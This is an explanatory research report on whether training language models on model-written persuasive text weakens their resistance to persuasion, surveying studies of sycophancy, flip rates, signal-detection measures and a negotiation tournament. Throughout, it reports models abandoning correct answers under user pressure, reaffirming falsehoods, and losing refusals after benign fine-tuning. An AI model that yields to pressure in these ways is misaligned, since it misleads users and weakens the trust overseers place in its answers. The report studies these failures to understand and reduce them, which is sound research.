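# Does training on model-written persuasive text make AI models easier to persuade?

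## The question and how persuasive text enters training

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece, an ability they learn from very large collections of writing. People used to write nearly all of that material, but developers now add synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote or rewrote. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a common method, in which a model rephrases web pages while keeping their information. It also lists several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer projects use far more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the 22-trillion-token corpus used for most of its open models. The system card for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material but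 doesn't give an amount.

Much model-written training text consists of worked problems and reworded web pages, but some of it tries to move a reader by argument, emotion or rhetoric. For example, a developer might have one model write several thousand heartfelt fundraising appeals and then train the next model on them. Suppose the next model is deployed as an assistant with access to somebody's money and receives a fundraising appeal. The question is whether it would give money more readily than it would have without that training.

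Both halves of the example are plausible. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 write short posts asking for donations to charity, and instructed it to use emotional language and avoid false claims. In two experiments with a total of 1,300 participants, the model's posts drew slightly more money than posts by behavioural-science students or paid lay writers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) trained models on such material, teaching them to copy the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment.

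This report is about persuasion resistance, which is how well a model keeps a correct answer or a justified refusal when someone presses the model to abandon it. More resistance is not always better. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and computers, points out that models also have to stay open to legitimate guidance. The goal is therefore discernment, the ability to accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones.

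### How persuasive current models are

The question matters more because AI models can write strong appeals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for cash prizes. Compared with a non-political chat, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also outperformed professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9 points.

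The results for donations were similar. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Compared with the comparison group, the average gift was 6.6 pence higher with the canvassers and 21.3 pence higher with the model.

Volume seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The count included inaccurate claims, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had. The prompts told the models to persuade with information, so some of the density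 of claims reflects the instruction. Still, the results suggest that strong persuasive text in a training set may be a long, confident series of factual claims, some of them false, which a reader watching only for emotional language would miss.

These are effects on people who had agreed to a paid survey and talked to strangers for small stakes. The effects also fade. When the team surveyed some participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. These results don't measure how the same text affects a model, but they do show what data a developer could collect. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts with persuasion scores to train persuasive models.

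### The stages of training

A text's effect on a model depends on the stage of training in which it is used. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually well documented open model, describes a typical order. Pretraining comes first, followed by a shorter "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and receives a score for each.

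In pretraining the model goes through documents from left to right and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to push down a number called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to what the author wrote, whether or not the author was honest.

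Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually conversations in which each message has a role, such as "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The loss formula stays the same, but the sum covers fewer tokens because developers normally mask the user's messages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model can see masked messages, but errors in predicting them add nothing to the loss. Only the assistant's reply is the training target, the part that the model learns to produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking, which is that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts.

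Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. A popular version, direct preference optimisation, starts from a measure of how far training has moved the model towards a response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The loss compares this shift for the chosen response $y_c$ with the shift for the rejected one $y_r$:

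$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model has shifted more towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one. Only the difference between these shifts matters, so the label on the pair is the formula's only standard of quality.

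Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, can be used at more than one of these stages. In its simple form, the teacher writes text and the student undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on it. In the newer on-policy form, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token, giving a positive signal where it would have assigned that token a higher probability than the student did. Lambert reports that text generated by stronger models has largely replaced human writing in fine-tuning data. The shift is less clear-cut for preference data, and leading companies still prize human judgements.

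### One appeal, four places in the data

Suppose a message describes a nine-year-old who walks two hours a day for clean water, and asks for $40 before midnight. An AI assistant that manages a donor's money replies that the story is moving, but the message names no registered charity and gives no reason for the deadline, so the assistant will check before sending anything. A developer can use this exchange in training in several ways.

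An appeal and its reply can enter training as a plain document. The model then learns to predict every token in both. If the appeal runs to 200 tokens and the reply to 50, four fifths of the predictions train the model to write appeals, and nothing marks either voice as the model's own. The fundraising developer's file is even more lopsided because it contains appeals and no replies. Quality control may not help much. The *K2-Horizon* developers deliberately do not verify their synthetic pretraining text, because strict checks would reduce its diversity. They remove mechanical faults such as cut-off or endlessly repeating passages, which would not catch a made-up deadline.

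The appeal can also be the reply that the model learns to imitate, as when a user asks for a fundraising letter and the assistant writes it. Training then rewards the model for producing the appeal in its own role, and the example contains no careful answer to it. In longer conversations, some developers compute the loss only on the assistant's last message, while others compute it on all of the assistant's messages. If the assistant is the persuader, computing the loss on all of its messages trains the model to produce each successive appeal for money.

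If the roles are reversed, the user sends the appeal and the model only reads it. The assistant's careful answer is the sole target, so training rewards a way of responding to appeals. If that answer were replaced with one that sends the $40 at once, the same appeal would help train the opposite habit. The appeal affects training even when it carries no loss of its own, because the model has to process it to predict the reply, and training changes that processing. Prompts are also not always masked. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on persuasive arguments with the prompt left in the loss, so labelling text a "prompt" does not establish whether the model learned to write it.

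The last route is a preference pair, and its effect depends on what the two halves are. They could be two answers to the appeal, with the careful one marked as better. Training would then strengthen the model's preference for checking first, or for paying if the labels were swapped. The halves could also be two appeals. Dalmiere and colleagues built such pairs from arguments for the same claim and marked as better the one that had shifted its readers' opinions more. Training on these pairs rewards the model for writing the stronger argument, but the pairs contain no information about how a reader should respond to either. The researchers measured how much the model shifted people's opinions and did not test whether the model itself had become easier to persuade.

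### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that training on model-written persuasive text erodes a model's resistance to persuasion, possibly through imitation. A model trained to write persuasively may keep trying to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) provides some evidence of this, since fine-tuning on harmless persuasion data made a model attempt persuasion more often without being asked, including on some plainly harmful topics. But a model that persuades more may not yield more. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), fifteen AI agents took turns asking each other for money and holding it. Their success at getting money had no detectable relation to their success at keeping it (a correlation of 0.14), although fifteen agents are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The imitation account therefore needs an extra step, perhaps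 that the model loses the habit of declining because nobody in its training data declines.

Familiarity could also make a model easier to persuade. Models tend to rate their own output above other models' (self-preference), and a model trained on a certain style of appeal might give that style too much weight. Or a student model might inherit susceptibility to persuasion from the teacher model that wrote its training data, possibly through text that never mentions the trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. Imitation requires the appeals to be training targets. Familiarity could also work through plain documents, and should make the model favour text in the style of its training data over equally good text in another style. Inheritance depends on which teacher wrote the data, and might not require the data to be persuasive.

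The opposite hypothesis is that exposure strengthens resistance, because a model that can predict a sales pitch must in some sense represent how pitches work. Dalmiere and colleagues cite two analogues from human psychology: the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which describes what people know about others' attempts to influence them, and William McGuire's 1961 inoculation theory. In the negotiation experiment, agents were less likely to give money on turns when they identified the persuasion attempt in their private notes, which hints that recognition helps. But this is a correlation, and the notes may partly reflect a decision the agent had already made. Inoculation is also a poor analogy for the fundraising case, because McGuire's treatment gave people a weakened argument together with its refutation, and a folder of appeals contains no refutations.

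That points to the third hypothesis, that persuasive text makes models neither easier nor harder to persuade unless the examples show how to respond. This follows fairly directly from the loss, because training on an appeal alone makes appeals more probable but doesn't teach the model what should come after one, while training on a reply teaches it a response, good or bad. If this is right, the developer's appeals alone should change resistance very little, and the effect of adding replies should depend on whether the replies resist the appeals or give in to them. I find this the most natural reading of the training objective, but networks generalise in ways that the objective does not dictate, so the hypothesis needs to be tested in experiments.

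There is little direct evidence. A proper test would train copies of one model on the same appeals in different positions, add matched appeals by human writers, and measure the response to sound and unsound requests separately. No known experiment does all of this. The closest is by Sadab and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small open model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant is always the persuader. They then gave the model a notional $100 and told it to keep as much as possible. It gave away 84% of the money, up from 12% before the training. In a separate run, they trained another small model on refusals, and the share of money it lost fell from 95% to 1%.

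The first result looks like erosion, but both results also fit the idea that the effect depends on the responses in the training examples. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparison dataset that mixed persuasion and refusals. It also did not compare model-written with human-written appeals. The model that learned to refuse showed resistance, keeping all its money in 98% of games, but the game could not test whether it can tell which requests to refuse, because every request was one it should turn down.

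## How easily current models are persuaded

Current models often abandon an answer when a user or another model argues against it. The rate varies widely between models and between ways of testing the same model. A high rate can mean that a model accepts bad arguments, good ones, or both.

### How researchers measure resistance

The simplest way to test this is to ask a model a question, challenge its answer and count how often the answer changes. This flip rate includes both right answers the model abandons and mistakes it corrects. *Performance of the Large Language Models* put four models through three rounds of challenges on 237 questions for China's nursing licence exam and counted the two kinds of change separately. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro dropped 43 correct answers and fixed 10 wrong ones, while a system called Sider Fusion dropped 27 and fixed 25. Gemini's counts look much worse because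 it started with more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix. The final scores imply that Gemini lost about 21% of its right answers and fixed 31% of its wrong ones, while Sider Fusion lost 19% and fixed 26%.

Small choices in the test also change the result. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, caving to wrong challenges and accepting right ones behave like a single tendency to change the answer. With longer replies, the two behave differently, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares earlier tests of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Some challenges in these tests only express doubt while others propose a rival answer, and some tests have no comparison condition without pressure. Scoring is also difficult. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026)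 found that models often surround a correction with affirming phrases, so a simple label of "agreed" or "disagreed" misses the mixture.

Researchers can measure persuasion more finely by asking the same question many times before and after showing the model one opposing message, then comparing how often each answer appears. This detects shifts in probability that checking for one changed answer would miss, but the size of a shift doesn't show whether the model moved towards the truth. A single exchange also can't show the effect of persistence. Research at the Rochester Institute of Technology found that a follow-up nudge raised agreement with false claims by 28% (RIT, *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*). Other tests use whole persuasive conversations, including those in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

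Researchers can also give a model arguments from two rival advocates, as happens in many real decisions, and check whether the better advocate wins more often than chance. However, a model that understood neither argument and picked at random would appear perfectly resistant to persuasion.

Finally, researchers can count the money that a model concedes, as in the negotiation tournament described earlier. The amount clearly shows what being persuaded cost the model, but a game without legitimate requests can't test whether the model can tell them from illegitimate ones.

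### Discernment and compliance

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates how well a judge tells two things apart from how readily the judge says yes. Call it a hit when a model accepts a sound argument, and a false alarm when it accepts an unsound one. The function $z$ converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

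$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})}{2}$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes sound arguments from unsound ones, and is zero when it accepts both equally often. The criterion $c$ measures the model's reluctance to accept arguments. It is positive when the model leans towards refusing and negative when it leans towards accepting.

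A hypothetical model accepts 80% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, so its $d'$ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Two different training runs change it as follows.

| Version | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After training A | 90% | 46% | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| After training B | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

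Training A made the model more willing to accept arguments in general but left its ability to tell good arguments from bad almost unchanged. After training B, the model lost much of that ability, though its overall willingness to accept arguments barely changed. A test with only unsound arguments would wrongly suggest that training A did more damage to the model's ability to judge arguments, because it would show 46% acceptance after training A and 40% after training B.

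Extra compliance can still be harmful. If 90 of every 100 fundraising appeals are unsound, the original model accepts 27 of those and the model from training A accepts about 41. In principle, a stricter threshold for accepting appeals would undo that harm, though it could not restore a lost ability to tell sound appeals from unsound ones. In practice, the threshold is hard to set. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction meant to reduce sycophancy. The instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct, disagreeing with the user's stance more than they did without it, and made a Llama model agree more.

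A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may be reluctant to revise its answers whatever the source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a suggestion from the user and the same suggestion from a source described as reliable. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Most of Opus 5's apparent robustness was therefore a general reluctance to revise, and Sonnet 5 responded more to the difference between the sources. Across the models tested, those that adopted the user's suggestion more often also tended to adopt the reliable source's more often.

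The theory is limited because its formulas assume that the model's impressions of sound and unsound arguments follow two bell curves of equal width, and because using them requires knowing which arguments are sound. That is feasible for factual questions but much harder for law or politics, so most studies of persuasion report only how much a model's position changes.

### Disagreement and repetition

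Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured those movements in seven open models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. A "judge" model and a "peer" model each labelled the same text and explained their choice. The tasks were to classify sentiment, detect sarcasm and answer yes-or-no common-sense questions. When the models disagreed, the judge saw both answers with their explanations and chose again. The study used 238,682 texts and repeated each round ten times per text.

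For a label $y$ that the peer favours, the shift is

$$\Delta^y = p_{\text{after}}(y) - p_{\text{before}}(y)$$

If the judge chose "sarcastic" in two of ten first-round trials and in nine of ten after the peer argued for it, the shift is 0.7. The researchers combined positive shifts into an influence score from 0 to 1 and counted negative shifts separately as backfires. Most pairings scored above 0.5, and many exceeded 0.75. Backfires occurred in about 7% of interactions on sentiment, 12% on common sense and 15% on sarcasm. For some pairings, the rate was over 40%.

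The receiving model mattered more than the persuader. Susceptibility varied almost twice as much as persuasiveness, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Neither size nor certainty reliably protected a model. Gemma 27B was the most susceptible judge on all three tasks, with scores from 0.78 to 0.89, although it almost always repeated the same label when it worked alone. Consistency is a poor guide to knowledge here, because Gemma consistently gave one label to 92% of the sarcasm items, while the human labels were split roughly evenly. It may have been easy to persuade because its label was a habit with little evidence behind it.

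Explanations sometimes made a model harder to sway. Llama 70B's influence over Qwen 72B was 0.13 in the main experiment, but it rose to 0.53 when the researchers removed both models' explanations and showed Qwen just the labels. It rose to 0.76 when they removed Qwen's own earlier answer. The same changes had little effect when Llama was the judge.

The study gives mixed evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that models find familiar text more persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B yielded most to copies of itself, and its influence scores were 17% to 79% lower when its peers were other models. Llama 70B yielded least to copies of itself, and its scores were 13% to 27% higher with other models. The comparison is imperfect because two copies of a model can disagree only on texts where that model gives inconsistent answers.

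Influence scores don't measure whether the judges improved. When the researchers checked the answers against human labels, they found that discussion helped most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally made sentiment classification worse. They tested only compressed versions of the models in a single exchange, so the figures may not apply to large commercial systems or long arguments.

The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) summarises a *Scientific Reports* study of longer conversations. The researchers repeated false statements to seven models during a conversation and separately made their prompts more and more argumentative. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models swung between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a single-turn test could have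 recorded either result. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected their errors every time they had a second chance to do so.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it often gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably, so its ranking may reflect the scoring more than how persuadable it is. All seven models were easier to persuade on obscure topics. The University of Arizona infers from this that more training data on a topic builds resistance. That is plausible, but the researchers compared topics in finished models and did not vary the training data.

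### Advocates, explanations and emotional appeals

In legal disputes, a decision-maker should respond to arguments without simply favouring the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Models then acted as judges in 20 set-ups, which differed in model size and the amount of reasoning allowed. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side, always from different advocates.

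Because each advocate argued either side at random, it should have won half its cases if the quality of the arguments had no effect. The study measures the departure from that half:

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' numbers of wins in $n$ trials, so a value of 0.1 means the stronger advocate won 60% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge. When the most and least persuasive advocates met, the range was 63% to 91%.

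GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, which made it look like the most independent judge, but its verdict changed in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. That is about as often as if it were choosing at random. In another test, the judges first decided without any arguments and then read one for the opposite side. GPT-5 nano switched 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% or 11% of trials, depending on its reasoning allowance, and changed its verdict in 11% when the order was reversed. Only Gemini seems to have relied on its own analysis, though both models might look resistant in the contest between advocates.

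The format of the conversation also mattered. The four Claude set-ups switched in 11% to 44% of trials when they read the opposing argument alone, but in 55% to 88% when a user made the same argument after the model had given its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy that arises when developers train models to be helpful. Laustsen and colleagues found the opposite effect in Qwen 72B, which was more resistant when its earlier answer was visible. A developer who tested only one format could misjudge how a model would behave in the other.

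It is less clear whether the judge models' decisions reflected the quality of the arguments or only the models' own preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Like the judge models, both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models were consistently least persuaded by it.

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to decide whether an answer to a question about an image was right. They kept the image and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The main set had 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause errors.

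The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. An ordinary justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, a step-by-step rationale by 13.8, and a deliberately persuasive argument by 12.5, so the added rhetoric had no extra effect on average. Other models rated how rhetorical each type of argument was, and their ratings did not correlate with its effect. This suggests that filtering training data for emotional or pushy language would miss much of the text that can mislead a model.

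The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers. With an ordinary justification, they accepted about 87% of correct answers, up from about 77%, and about 70% of wrong ones, up from about 58%. This resembles training A in the invented example. The average criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, while $d'$ changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

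Averages hide differences between the judges, since $d'$ rose for about half of them and fell for the rest. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Explanations borrowed from unrelated questions made all 14 judges more likely to reject, so the presence of extra text alone doesn't explain why judges were persuaded. Lack of knowledge wasn't the whole cause either, because persuasive explanations still cut the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on a separate set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time. Instructions to judge conservatively helped on average, but the benefit varied greatly between models.

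Emotional appeals can work against the person who makes them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the defendants' statements, which sought sympathy, justified the conduct or expressed remorse, so this is a direct test of model-written emotional text. Across 432,000 decisions, the study compared verdicts with and without the statement on a severity scale from 0 to 15.

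Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts didn't change. When verdicts did change, the statements had often backfired, and the average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated regret as an admission of guilt, and others cited inconsistencies in the statement. The average effects were small, ranging from a reduction of 0.55 points in Gemini 3 Flash to an increase of 0.59 points in Qwen3.

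More emotional statements went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, but remorse made no clear difference in half of them. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics influenced verdicts more consistently. The backfires can't be attributed to emotional language alone, because the statements also gave the jurors new claims to weigh and were compared with no statement at all. The models were also playing characters, and might respond differently to an appeal addressed to them as assistants. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that models are generally persuaded by moving stories.

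### Have newer models become easier to persuade?

The available comparisons show no consistent decline in resistance to persuasion from older to newer models, although some recent models are trained on far more synthetic data than earlier ones. If such data lowered resistance and nothing else changed, newer models should be easier to persuade.

Some results suggest that newer models are harder to persuade. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the Arizona study, was the most vulnerable to repeated falsehoods. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini agreed with users much less than ChatGPT-3.5 and the older Davinci model did. The newer models also gave many more neutral answers, so they may agree less partly because they take a position less often.

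The trend since 2024 is flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy by the balance of supporting and opposing considerations a model offered someone leaning towards a decision, and plotted it against the model's release date. Every model gave more support than opposition. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the trend has been −0.24 percentage points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This measure shows how one-sided a model's first reply is, which is related to persuasion resistance but doesn't test whether the model would abandon a correct answer. DelusionEval, a Stanford test that replays real users' conversations, found no steady improvement with newer models, larger models or more reasoning. However, a paper on Holistic DPO, a training method, reports rising sycophancy in newer open models.

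Even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to training data, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, including size. In the study of image judges, ordinary justifications lowered the rate at which the smallest Qwen model rejected wrong answers by about 40 points, compared with 18 for the largest, but among the Gemma models the rate fell most for the middle-sized one. Suttle and Lillis found that larger models usually held out better against a single argument, but the results were less consistent in the contest between rival advocates. A generation that includes more small models could therefore look easier to persuade on one test and harder on another, whatever its training data.

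Newer models also reason more before they answer. In the one-sided legal tests, the set-ups with more reasoning were less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons, a slight and inconsistent advantage. If a test cuts off replies early, a model that needs space to reason may be persuaded more often than it would be in ordinary use. The limit would have less effect on an older model that answers briefly.

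Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, is probably the most serious complication. Developers use it to make models helpful, which can encourage deference, and to reduce sycophancy. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which share a developer and a version number, differ by 57 points in adopting users' suggestions. If synthetic pretraining data made models easier to persuade, better post-training could offset that effect and leave a flat trend.

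Total synthetic data is also a poor proxy for the amount of persuasive text, and none of these comparisons includes the number of model-written appeals in each model's training data.

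## Experiments that train a model to persuade

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing finished models by training a copy of one model on persuasion and giving the copy and the original the same requests. Sadab and colleagues came closest to doing this in their negotiation tournament. Other researchers have trained models to persuade but measured only how persuasive the models became.

### The negotiation game

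In the game, a requester tries to raise money for a cause from a holder. The requester may use emotion, urgency or logic, but not threats or deception. The holder starts with $100, which its instructions describe as a lottery win. It may donate or invest if that seems reasonable, but should prioritise keeping as much as possible. Each side sends up to ten messages, and only the holder can see how much is left. Before every message, both players also write reasoning that the opponent never sees.

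A separate model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads each of the holder's replies and counts only the amounts the holder explicitly commits. The researchers compared its readings with labels that two people gave to 300 replies. On a random sample of 60, Grok's average error was 22 cents.

Fifteen models played each other in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games. Because every requester met both strong and weak holders, the researchers could separate a persuasive requester from a persuadable holder. They modelled the share of the money that changed hands, $y$, as

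$$y = \mu + f + r_i + h_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $f$ is the effect of the type of appeal, $r_i$ is requester $i$'s tendency to extract money, $h_j$ is holder $j$'s tendency to give it away, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Differences between holders accounted for 47% of the variance in $y$, and differences between requesters for 2%. A few extreme agents widened this gap. The shares were 22% and 4% when the researchers left out three holders that lost almost nothing and two models that the researchers had fine-tuned. Laustsen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their classification tasks.

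The type of appeal made little difference to how much money requesters raised. In half the games the requester spoke for one person in need, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. Requesters named a protagonist in 80% of their messages about one person and in 44% of those about a group. They raised 19.8% of the money with appeals for one person and 22.0% with appeals for a group, and a statistical test ruled out any effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

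The holder gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%. Holders who first gave more than $50 went on to give everything in 95% of games, compared with 4% for those who first gave $5 or less.

This pattern suggests that a model could be tested quickly by sending it a plausible opening request and recording whether it commits any money. Models that more often gave nothing on the first turn lost less overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73. Twenty opening exchanges per model predicted its losses in its other games about as well. The test can be misleading for individual models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave something in 73% of its openings but lost only 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

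### What happened after persuasion training

Sadab and colleagues tested one model, the open 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, both before and after training. They trained it on 8,000 dialogues, about 1.9 million words in all, from public collections covering eight subjects such as charity, health and finance. The assistant is always the persuader in these dialogues, so they contain almost no examples of it declining a request. The tuned model then joined the tournament under the same prompts as the original.

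| Qwen3-8B as holder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $100 given away | 12.4% | 83.5% |
| Games in which it kept more than half | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| Games in which it gave something on the first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Average gift on the first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |
| Words of compliance per 100 words of private reasoning | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Words of resistance per 100 words of private reasoning | 4.2 | 1.4 |
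| Turns in which the reasoning named a persuasion attempt | 4.3% | 3.3% |

The tuned model didn't hold out and then gradually wear down. By the end of the second turn it had given away about half its money on average. (The paper is slightly inconsistent about the first-turn gift, with $29.78 in a table and $28.50 in a chart, but the difference is too small to matter.)

The model became much easier to persuade, but the training may have done little to make it more persuasive, which was the goal. As a requester, the tuned model raised 19.8% of its opponents' money, against 9.1% for the original. However, technical failures ended half of the original's 70 games as requester on the first turn, and the researchers scored these as zero. Without those games, the original's average would be about 18%.

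Sadab and colleagues trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same dialogues. It gave away 43.0% as a holder, the second-highest share in the tournament. But the untrained version didn't take part, so it's unclear whether training raised that share. Mistral Nemo, a small model which the researchers hadn't trained to persuade, gave away 42.8%.

### Other possible causes

Compression or different settings, rather than the persuasive text, may have changed Qwen3-8B's behaviour. The researchers ran the original through an online service, but ran the tuned version on their own hardware in a compressed form that stores the model's parameters less precisely. A small model can lose this badly without any persuasion training. In another of their experiments, an untuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, also run locally in compressed form, gave away 94.8% of its money. That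 model was half the size and faced different opponents, so its result doesn't prove that compression weakened the larger one. Testing the untuned 8B model in the same compressed form would show whether it did.

The lack of a comparison dataset is a bigger problem, because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogues with an assistant that always cooperates might have had a similar effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models on harmless datasets and measured how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests.

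In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on mathematics problems, it still refused. Qwen3-8B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 23% to 34% after nine of its fifteen lighter training runs. None of the datasets was designed to teach persuasion. The comparison is loose, because a request for a donation is not a prohibited request, but the results show that ordinary fine-tuning can make Qwen3-8B refuse fewer harmful requests.

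The researchers removed hedging from the dialogues and added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's messages, and these edits could also affect the results. A careful reply to a fundraiser often consists largely of hedging, such as "I'd want to check first". Training a model to hedge less and show more warmth might make it more generous even if the arguments in the dialogues have no effect. Training a version on the unedited text would help separate the effect of the edits from that of the arguments.

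Sadab and colleagues also don't report how many of the dialogues a model wrote, and describe the sources only as public persuasion corpora. The experiment is therefore evidence about persuasive training text in general, and its data might include few model-written appeals.

### Lost scepticism or a lost habit of declining?

If the persuasion corpus did cause the change, the model may have become worse at recognising weak appeals, or it may still recognise them but no longer reject them. A developer may be able to restore the habit of rejecting weak appeals with a modest number of examples, but restoring the ability to recognise them could need more extensive retraining.

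Words of resistance fell by 67% in the private reasoning, but this may not show a loss of scepticism. The word list mixes signs of suspicion, such as "scam" and "verify", with "keep" and "retain", which describe holding on to money. A model that has decided to give will use fewer of these words whatever it thinks of the appeal. The researchers acknowledge that their lists partly measure the decision itself.

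How often the model explicitly named persuasion is a better indicator, and this fell only from 4.3% to 3.3% of turns. The rate had little room to fall because the original model rarely named the tactics used against it, yet that model still kept most of its money. Results from other holders also show that models that notice persuasion more often do not necessarily resist it better. Claude Opus 4.6 named a persuasion attempt in 21.5% of its turns and gave away 30.2% of its money, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in 4.6% and gave away 5.6%.

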